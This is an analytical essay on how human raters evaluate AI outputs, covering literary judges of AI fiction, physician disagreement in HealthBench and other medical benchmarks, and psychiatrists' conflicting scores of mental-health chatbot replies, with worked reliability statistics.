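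The general readers' low kappas could mean that their tastes differ or that many of them chose carelessly. The study excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but nobody can properly read two 450-word excerpts that fast, so this check would catch only the most careless readers. Showing readers some pairs twice would help distinguish the two explanations, since people with firm but different tastes should make the same choices again.

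A panel's average can still be useful when agreement between its readers is low. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one reader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.62 for the average of 19 general readers on the prompted pairs and 0.68 for the average of three MFA readers. The two averages were about equally repeatable, even though the panels favored different texts.

The panels may also have judged different qualities. Both had the same instructions for judging quality, which listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider and defined fluency as natural and smooth writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges often praised a text because it flowed well or was easier to follow, which is close to those criteria. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. In one pair, an expert admired an excerpt's idiosyncratic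 voice, while a lay judge had to reread it and preferred the simpler excerpt. Lay judges might have chosen differently if the instructions had asked which excerpt was more original.

### The MFA as a criterion

Chakrabarty and colleagues give two main reasons for choosing MFA writers as judges. They argue that good writers are likely to be good readers, and that researchers can find people with MFA training through institutional records, whereas talented writers without formal training are hard to sample. They also point to famous alumni, who by their list include 16 of the 20 young authors *The New Yorker* singled out in 2010.

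Many successful writers took the degree, but that is weak evidence that most people who take it have exceptional judgment, because the successful writers may be a small share of its graduates.

The panel was also less senior than the label "expert" suggests. Chakrabarty and Dhillon list its 28 members as 27 MFA candidates and one person with a PhD in English, all aged 25 to 35. Several have since won major fellowships or signed book contracts. But Marco and colleagues reserve "expert" for professionals such as critics, authors and professors, and place creative writing students between experts and lay readers, so the two studies could classify the same person differently.

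The MFA readers had also written the competing human texts. None judged their own, but three people wrote for each author, and the published rules didn't prohibit readers from judging a rival's version of a passage they had also attempted. They might have favored the human excerpts because similar programs had taught them to value that kind of prose, or they might have judged rivals harshly. Neither bias seems likely to explain the whole change from 27% to 58%, since the same people wrote the human excerpts in both conditions. A panel of editors or critics who had written nothing for the study would have avoided the problem.

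Shared training could also explain some of the MFA readers' agreement. In interviews afterward, one of them compared AI's uniform voice to "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". Another admitted that they had perhaps looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. If the programs teach one taste, their students will agree whether or not that taste is a good guide to literary merit.

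### Which general readers?

The general readers raise a similar problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues required them to have a college degree, to have been born in the US or UK, and to have a perfect record on Prolific, but didn't require them to read fiction. They still call these readers broadly representative of the book-buying public.

People who read a lot of literary writing may judge differently. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave avid readers 8,000-word excerpts from books in a human and an AI translation. The readers preferred the human translations, although they had trouble telling which ones were human. Every automatic metric and LLM judge scored the AI translations higher. Translation is a different task from imitation, and the length of the excerpts may matter too. The quality of the AI translations varied more within a book, which a reader of 450 words could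 easily miss.

A large panel of general readers can't make up for a small set of texts. In a Villanova University study, readers found AI short stories more engaging than human ones but valued a story more if they thought a person had written it, according to CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026). The study had 1,682 readers, but they read only three human stories and three AI versions of them, the Chinese newspaper 新京报 reports in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026).

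### Modeling what readers reward

Marco and colleagues try to explain the conflicting studies by estimating what each reader values. They collected 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers from five datasets. Four are the datasets in the first table above, excluding the poems, and the fifth contains stories that crowdworkers rated. The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, variety of themes and changes in emotional tone.

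The idea is that a reader gives each feature a weight, and a story's value to that reader is the weighted sum of its feature scores. Suppose story A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for thematic variety, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| | Weight on readability | Weight on thematic variety | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Reader 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

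The readers agree about what the stories are like but disagree about which is better.

In practice, Marco and colleagues used a more flexible model. For each reader, they formed pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently, then trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict the preferred story from differences in the stories' features. They recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions and used these contributions to sort the readers into two clusters.

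One cluster was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly experts, who gave more weight to themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. The writing students were split between the two. The clusters largely matched expertise even though the sorting procedure had no information about who was an expert.

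However, each group of readers had rated different texts, so the clusters may partly reflect the texts rather than the readers. The business students rated 80-word synopses, which contain on average fewer than two kinds of rhetorical device each, while the experts rated short stories, which contain about ten. A feature that is almost absent from a set of texts can do little to predict anyone's preferences among them. The writing students offer a fairer comparison because they all rated stories from one prompt, but each rated only 13, which is very few for estimating the influence of 17 features. Applying the method to Chakrabarty and colleagues' published data, in which both panels judged the same pairs, would be a much stronger test.

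### Whose taste should count

One position is that expert taste should be the standard. Trained readers agree with each other more than general readers do, and they can point to the lines that persuaded them. They also notice things that take experience to see, such as clichés, which readers recognize only after meeting them many times. General readers may therefore come to share the experts' view of AI prose as they read more of it. This is a guess, because no study here followed readers over time, but researchers could test it.

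Marco and colleagues take the opposite position, that what counts as good writing depends on the reader and that differences between readers are not errors. The strong agreement among MFA readers doesn't refute this, since it may only reflect their shared training. Marco and colleagues also cite a milder view, that literary quality is relative to a class of readers whose judgments agree. The general readers' kappas were between 0.08 and 0.26, so "college-educated people" hardly form such a class, and their average judgment may describe few of them. Narrower groups, such as regular readers of crime novels, might fit better.

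I think the relative view is right for most practical purposes, but it obliges researchers to say which readers they mean.

A publisher that wants to predict sales needs evaluators who buy its books, and a literary magazine needs evaluators similar to its editors. Chakrabarty and colleagues are mainly interested in copyright law, where courts ask whether AI text could replace an author's books in the market. General readers are the more relevant panel for that question, although choosing between two unlabeled excerpts is very different from buying a novel.

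The models in that study date from 2024, so its results don't show how either panel would judge the best current systems.

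## Medical answers: physicians, specialties and borderline cases

Few people would let general readers decide whether a chatbot handled chest pain correctly. The medical profession's standards settle most questions of this kind, so researchers hire physicians. Because physicians often disagree, researchers must also decide which ones to hire and how many should grade each answer. Much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025.

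### How HealthBench used physicians

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI, a language model wrote most of them from types of situation that physicians had listed. The rest came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from health questions that people often type into Google.

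HealthBench groups its conversations by what the chatbot must do, not by medical specialty. The seven themes are emergency referrals, asking for missing context, global health, health data tasks, adapting to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and giving the right amount of detail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so a HealthBench score doesn't estimate how often a chatbot answers typical patients well.

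Physicians wrote a rubric (a list of criteria) for each conversation, with a median of 11 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a response's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, 6 for warning them not to drive and 5 for listing symptoms to watch for, and subtracts 8 for recommending a drug the user is allergic to. A response that tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive, but lists no symptoms and recommends the drug, scores (9 + 6 − 8) / 20 = 0.35.

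GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. To check its decisions, OpenAI had physicians grade 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 got a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 averages a score for recognizing met criteria and a score for recognizing unmet ones. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, but a grader that always answered "met" would get only about 0.44. When physicians were compared with each other, they got between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

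However, this check covered only 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had validated and which apply to many conversations. Most criteria are specific to one conversation. They made up 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews.

Some of these criteria contain mistakes. When Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric subtracted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and also subtracted 10 points for advice to stop the same medication, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria that nobody reconciled.

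An answer can also score low on a rubric without falling below ordinary medical practice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a similar Chinese test with 30 criteria per case. When physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that their answers met 34% of the criteria on average. Many of the physicians in this exercise were residents, and people answering a question don't usually try to cover 30 points. A rubric can therefore help compare chatbots even if it doesn't show what score is good enough.

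### Where the disagreement lies

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed the grades from OpenAI's check, 60,896 in all, from 186 of the physicians. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. To find out why grades vary, the analysis codes "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and treats each grade as a sum:

grade = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + leftover

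| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Leftover | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician share measures only whether some physicians pass more responses overall than others do. It can be zero even if they never agree:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | Met | Met | Not met | Not met | 50% |
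| Physician B | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | 50% |

Two physicians gave the same grade about 78% of the time, but this is only modest agreement. Because 77% of grades were "met", they would agree 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the leftover variation to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and being inconsistent from one occasion to the next. But their formula has no term for the individual case, so the leftover variation also includes real differences in quality that both graders recognized.

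The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance is within cases. The variance of two grades is 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match. Physicians disagreed in about 22% of pairs, so the average variance within a case is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, or about 61% of the total of 0.18. Leniency accounts for 2.4 percentage points of this, and disagreement about particular cases plus inconsistency accounts for the other 59 or so. That leaves about 23 points of the leftover variance for differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

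No physician graded the same case twice, so these data don't show how much of the disagreement between physicians comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. That inconsistency could be large. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Disagreement between physicians is also common elsewhere. In trials of psychiatric diagnosis, the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

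Replacing one physician with another would therefore barely change a chatbot's average over thousands of cases, but it could easily change the verdict on one answer. Removing the votes of seven outlying graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. In machine translation, by contrast, some professionals gave nearly twice as many penalty points as others. A grader's general strictness probably matters less when the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about one criterion than when it is to mark every error.

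Clearer criteria may also do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explain 15.8% of the variation in grades, but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Criteria that call for a value judgment produce somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but this distinction and two measures of length together explain only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

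Physicians disagree most about responses of middling quality. This is partly a result of how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the share of physicians' grades that were "met", and when that share is near 100%, physicians must have mostly agreed. The pattern remained in a version that excluded the grades under examination, but it explained only about 3% of the variation. Calling a response "borderline" therefore partly restates that physicians disagreed about it and doesn't explain why.

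### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

A better clue comes from labels that a separate group of physicians had given some of the conversations. The labels distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce, for example when a detail is missing or a phrase is ambiguous, from uncertainty in medicine itself.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
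| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplies the odds of disagreement by about 2.55 compared with no uncertainty. The odds ratio for medical uncertainty alone is 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), which is consistent with a small effect but not with a doubling of the odds.

A plausible explanation is that physicians fill in missing details differently. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning their age or other medicines. One physician may picture a healthy adult and accept a short yes. Another may picture someone with kidney disease and mark the response down for not asking. If the patient's details are complete but the science is unsettled, both can agree that a good response mentions the uncertainty.

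The comparison is observational, though, and conversations with missing facts may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the chatbot asked for the right information. A stronger test would be to add the missing facts to a random half of the conversations and check whether disagreement falls. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing facts to every conversation would leave most of the disagreement in place.

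It would also make the test less realistic, because patients do leave out details. Researchers could instead keep the incomplete questions and tell graders what to assume about the patient, or when to expect the chatbot to ask for more information.

Agreement also depends on what physicians are grading. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through Upwork to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, both as a whole and one sentence at a time. The table shows their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess choose each category equally often.

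| | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Physicians can check one sentence for errors fairly easily, but they need the whole answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. They agreed least about risks, where they had to decide what the answer should have included. The kappa of 0.90 for correctness may overstate their agreement, because this kind of kappa stays high when nearly every sentence is correct. Rating six sentences took almost twice as long as rating the whole answer, but rating only three gave similar results.

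### Does the specialty have to match?

Bologna and colleagues' panel included physicians from pathology, radiology and surgery, although the questions were about general primary care. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on complex cases, gave its six physicians only cases from their own clinical domains. Matching physicians to cases by specialty seems safer, but a study that matches every case can't show whether matching affects the evaluations.

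Borgohain and Mariathas looked for an effect in HealthBench and found none (p = 0.40). The released grades identify physicians only by anonymous codes, so they had to infer each physician's specialty. They used a language model to sort the conversations into specialties, then assumed that each physician's specialty was the one they had graded most often. On average, this specialty made up only 42% of the conversations a physician graded. Family medicine and internal medicine together account for 41% of all the conversations, so a cardiologist who graded a broad mix could easily have been counted as a family doctor. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect.

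Even if the specialties had been correct, the test would have measured whether physicians disagree less within their specialty, not whether they grade better. A cardiologist who notices a dangerous error that a family doctor misses is grading better, but will increase disagreement.

In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two versions of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, called the versions "comparable" in 22 scenarios, mostly ones outside gastroenterology. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers left out these 22. Dropping one rater's ties tends to raise agreement anyway, but the concentration of ties outside the rater's specialty suggests that specialists may choose a neutral answer when they don't feel competent. A separate option for "outside my expertise" would keep such answers from counting as evidence that two outputs are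 equally good.

Specialists may also be stricter in their own field, as some reviewers of funding applications are. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), whose panel was dominated by internists, suggests this as a reason why AI answers on internal medicine got a median validity rating of 3, compared with 4 in most specialties. But answers on neurology and dermatology also got 3, and an earlier study had found AI diagnoses less accurate in all three fields, so the answers in those fields may have been worse.

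A rater's seniority could also affect scores. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist scored AI answers about eye problems lower than a resident did on accuracy, completeness and empathy. There was only one rater at each level, though, so the difference may reflect the individuals rather than their seniority.

To show clearly whether a physician's specialty affects grading, a study would need physicians from at least two specialties to grade the same set of answers, drawn from each of those specialties, with known errors planted in some. Researchers could then count how many errors each group caught and how many correct statements it rejected.

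### Retinal photographs and adjudication

An older study came closer to this design, though it used photographs instead of written answers. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) examined how physicians grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists and three general ophthalmologists independently graded the same photographs, of which 1,813 were clear enough to use. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. They used this consensus as the answer key.

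Here, sensitivity is the share of photographs with at least moderate disease that a grader identified as such. Specificity is the share of the other photographs that the grader rated below moderate.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists | 74–82% | 99% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88% | 99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |

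The average retina specialist had a sensitivity of 77% and the average general ophthalmologist 75.5%. A majority vote of three people raised sensitivity by 8 to 11 percentage points, much more than specialization did. The answer key also favored the specialists, because it was their own consensus. On this task, three general ophthalmologists were more useful than one retina specialist.

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs that showed at least moderate disease according to the consensus they reached through discussion. Graders often overlooked tiny bulges in blood vessels or mistook dust on the lens for disease, and a colleague can point out such mistakes. But the specialists also refined the boundaries between grades as they talked, and said afterward that they had been more precise than in everyday practice, so some of the 25 may reflect a changed definition.

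Google's grading algorithm seemed to improve more between two versions when the answer key was the specialists' consensus than when it was their majority vote. The probability that the algorithm would rate a random photograph with disease as more suspicious than a random one without it rose from 0.942 to 0.986 with the consensus as the key, and from 0.952 to 0.986 with the majority vote.

Specialists also need training in the rating task itself. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists without such training graded 670 eyes and all agreed on 385. They all agreed on the grades of only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild.

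A written answer, unlike a photograph, may have no overlooked detail to point to. Discussion can correct a misread sentence, but it can also make a junior physician defer to a senior one. Researchers should therefore keep the independent grades and report how many changed after discussion. An LLM judge can also match a consensus, or a median of several ratings, more easily than one person's grades. That may be partly why all nine automated graders in Hisada and colleagues' study agreed with the consensus better than two physicians agreed with each other.

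The number of people who grade medical images for AI testing varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. One person graded the images in 17% of the datasets, two people in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The number was not specified for the rest.

### Local knowledge

A specialist who knows the disease may not know how patients get care in another country. In one HealthBench conversation in Brazilian Portuguese, a user has chest pain, and one rubric criterion awards 9 points for giving Brazil's emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues translated the conversation and rubric into Japanese and collected 54 responses from 18 models. None earned the 9 points. After the researchers changed the criterion to Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of the same 54 responses earned the points.

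GPT-5.5 drafted most of the changes for Japan, and Japanese physicians accepted, revised or rejected them. The researchers then graded the same responses with both the translated and the adapted rubrics. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. It also changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were the same in both versions, where the only possible cause was the automated grader's inconsistency. The models' ranking stayed similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82. A translated rubric may therefore be adequate for choosing between models but not for deciding whether a particular answer is safe for a Japanese patient.

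Replacing foreign names is not always enough. Reviewers found draft criteria that named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question. Such a criterion looks local, so only someone who knows the health system would notice the problem.

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used a panel chosen partly for its local knowledge. Six Rwandan clinicians rated answers that five AI models and other Rwandan clinicians had written to questions from community health workers. A district hospital and a national health agency selected the raters to represent judgment in frontline care. All six were general practitioners with three to five years of experience, although an earlier paper using their ratings, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, describes the recruitment as targeting "senior doctors".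 They would be a weak panel for rare diseases, but they presumably know which treatments a rural clinic can offer.

Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, then discussed any scores more than one point apart with a supervisor. The researchers compared these scores with those of five LLM judges. They counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a quality if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching the clinicians by this standard on four of the 11 qualities. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Most judges' scores were further from the clinicians' when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

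The clearest difference was in ratings of demographic bias, such as advice that treats patients differently because of their sex or ethnicity. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw some potential for bias. Williams and colleagues conclude that the judges can't recognize it. They may be right, but the study didn't independently check which answers were biased. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study of cases from Kenya, answers from both clinicians and AI received near-perfect ratings for demographic bias. The Kenyan answers may have been less biased, or the raters may have understood the question differently.

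The Rwandan clinicians also favored answers written by people. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for human answers as for AI answers. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, but Rwandan clinicians also wrote the human answers, which may therefore have fitted local practice better.

The study can't separate local knowledge from other differences between people and LLM judges, because no physicians from elsewhere rated the same answers. A panel of general practitioners from another country, with similar experience and the same instructions, would show how much of the gap comes from knowing Rwanda.

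## Mental health and empathy: when trained raters disagree

Raters can use a reference book to check whether a chatbot got a drug dose right, but not whether it comforted someone in the right way. Trained raters may therefore disagree because they hold different views of good care, not just because one of them overlooked something.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked that psychiatrist and two others to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each. The messages covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with delusions, and varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it.

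The psychiatrists did not know which model had written a reply. They scored each reply on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a rubric that described every score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. The table shows the average scores given by each of the three psychiatrists (A, B and C) and the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores.

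| Factor | A | B | C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

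Every factor has an ICC below 0.40, which is conventionally considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC, but only to 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening. The largest gap between two psychiatrists' averages is 1.69 points, on boundaries.

On the two harm factors, 5 is the safest score, so C judged the replies the least harmful. Jafari and colleagues read these scores in reverse and conclude that C saw the most danger. C was strict mainly about boundaries and empathy. Across the other six factors, C averaged 4.01, higher than B's 3.82.

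The ICCs may make the disagreement look larger than it was, because most of these replies scored well and so differed little in quality. Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for a reply lay from their average. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3, the average distance is 0.44 points. It was 0.60 for replies about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the least disputed subject. Replies about hallucinations were as disputed as those about suicide, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues think this is probably because psychiatrists tolerate risk differently and disagree about how firmly an AI should direct someone in danger. The gap between suicide and ADHD is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26 points) because each subject had only 36 replies.

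### How agreement can be worse than chance

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Alpha is negative when two scores for the same reply differ more, on average, than two scores picked at random from the whole study. This can happen merely because raters use different parts of the scale.

Suppose A and B give every reply a 4 and C gives every reply a 2. For each reply, the three pairs of scores differ by 0, 2 and 2, so the average squared difference is (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2.67. Two scores picked at random from the whole study differ only 4/9 of the time, partly because both may come from the same psychiatrist. Their average squared difference is 4 × 4/9 = 1.78. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.67/1.78 = −0.5, although the psychiatrists never contradict each other about which reply is better.

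The real ratings looked somewhat like this. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as some psychiatrists scoring high where others scored low. But the ICC for boundaries is tiny but positive, so on average the psychiatrists leaned slightly toward the same ranking. Adding a constant to C's scores would raise alpha, but the scores would still contain almost no information about which replies set better boundaries.

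### Three outlooks on one reply

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not try again. C emphasized cultural and social context. Because a chatbot can't determine how isolated users are or what care they can get, C gave high scores for boundaries only when the reply reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

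Here is a made-up example. A user writes that they are drinking more and that the hangovers are hurting their work and marriage. The chatbot lists the risks of heavy drinking, recommends seeing a doctor and gives a helpline number. The reply reads like a leaflet and never mentions that an AI wrote it. The psychiatrists might score it like this:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (5 is safest) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
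| Empathy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Boundaries | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |

In the rubric, a 3 for boundaries describes a chatbot that gives a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is slightly too directive. This reply has no disclaimer, so the score closest to its 3.3 average doesn't describe it. One added sentence would probably satisfy C on boundaries, while B would want a warmer reply. Developers who trained a model on the averages would lose both pieces of information.

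### Would more calibration help?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already practiced together, and longer discussion might make them conform instead of judging independently. The interviews showed that they had different philosophies and weren't confused about the rubric. There may also be no right answer for them to reach.

These arguments are most convincing for boundaries, but even there the scale caused part of the problem. It combined two questions, whether the chatbot states its role and whether it leaves diagnosis and treatment to professionals. A 2 means no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral when one is needed. Neither score fits a reply with a referral but no disclaimer, like the one above. Rater A seems to have scored the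 referral, and Rater C the missing disclaimer. With two separate yes-or-no questions, they would probably have agreed on both answers, and it would have been easy to see that they disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

Some of the disagreement may also have ordinary causes. B pointed out that raters may picture different users, as physicians may have done in HealthBench when details were missing. Raters can check some aspects of correctness against medical evidence. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time. The interviews can't rule out these causes, because people who explain their scores afterward may describe a more consistent philosophy than the one they used.

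In other studies, raters with a shared framework have agreed more. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) had six trained clinicians rate how safely a chatbot responded to possible suicide risk in 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three agreed on 75% of ratings. The rubric settles the dispute between A and C by classing a chatbot's failure to mention being an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm.

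All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, which may have made it easier for them to agree. Some of the agreement was also automatic, because a clinician who found no sign of risk on the first of five scales did not have to judge the other four. A clinician can also follow the rule on disclaimers while thinking it too lenient.

In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), mental health experts classified strains in the relationship between counselor and client. They matched the reference label 73% of the time with six broad categories and 56% of the time with 14 narrower ones. Experts who knew the classification scheme better tended to match the reference label more often.

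Writing a detailed rubric can take many rounds of discussion. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) refined its 22 safety criteria for chatbots' conversations with teenagers over 11 rounds of clinician review, discussion and scoring. None of these studies tested whether such work settles disputes of principle, so Jafari and colleagues may be right that calibration would not remove them. But they haven't shown that the rest of the disagreement would remain after calibration.

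### Would more raters help?

A larger panel would at least show how common each outlook is. With one psychiatrist per outlook, nobody can tell whether C represents a school of thought within psychiatry or is just unusually strict. Even in a random sample, one strict rater in three would be compatible with anything from about 1% to 91% of psychiatrists being strict. Jafari and colleagues did not choose the three at random. They chose them partly for their different backgrounds, which may have increased the disagreement, and all three trained in the United States.

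More raters would also make the averages more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would require ten psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries, if the added psychiatrists' ratings varied as much as those of the first three.

In a study from Japan, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counseling experts rated 18 simulated sessions in Japanese between an AI counselor and an AI client. They used scales from motivational interviewing, an approach in which counselors help clients find their own reasons to change. Formal training in this kind of scoring takes about 40 hours. Kiuchi and colleagues did not calibrate the raters, because a specially trained team would be hard to assemble for every study.

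The published reliability of the panel's average assumes 15 raters, but each session had only 8 to 10. The last column of the table gives the reliability for nine raters, the median, estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Scale | One expert | Average of 15 | Average of 9 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
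| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Individual experts agreed with one another about as poorly as the American psychiatrists did, so poor agreement isn't unique to those three psychiatrists. But their average ratings were steady enough to tell counselors apart. GPT-4-turbo's sessions scored 0.83 points higher overall when it followed a structured procedure than when it had only a minimal instruction.

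The exception was "softening sustain talk", which means responding well to a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients seldom resisted, so the experts had little to judge. Making the clients more realistic would probably help more than adding raters.

### Why a stable average doesn't settle a dispute of principle

Suppose some psychiatrists think a referral is enough, while others insist on a disclaimer. Both groups score two replies, and the last two columns show the average scores for panels with different mixes of the two groups.

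| | Referral is enough | Disclaimer required | Panel split 70/30 | Panel split 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply without a disclaimer | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Cooler reply with a disclaimer | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The warm reply wins if 70% of the panel thinks a referral is enough, and the cooler one wins if 60% does. If researchers hired thousands of psychiatrists in either proportion, the winner for that proportion would be the same almost every time. This consistency wouldn't show that either view is right, because the winner depends on whom the researchers hired. A large random sample of psychiatrists would show which view is more common, but a majority of a profession can be wrong, and users may care about something else.

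### Experts who agreed better about empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by three experts and by crowdworkers. They rated 200 text conversations, in which one person described a problem and another offered support, on 21 scales from four frameworks. Median agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between experts but only 0.33 between the crowd's average and the experts' median score. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 scales.

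In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others marked it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or demonstrating understanding.

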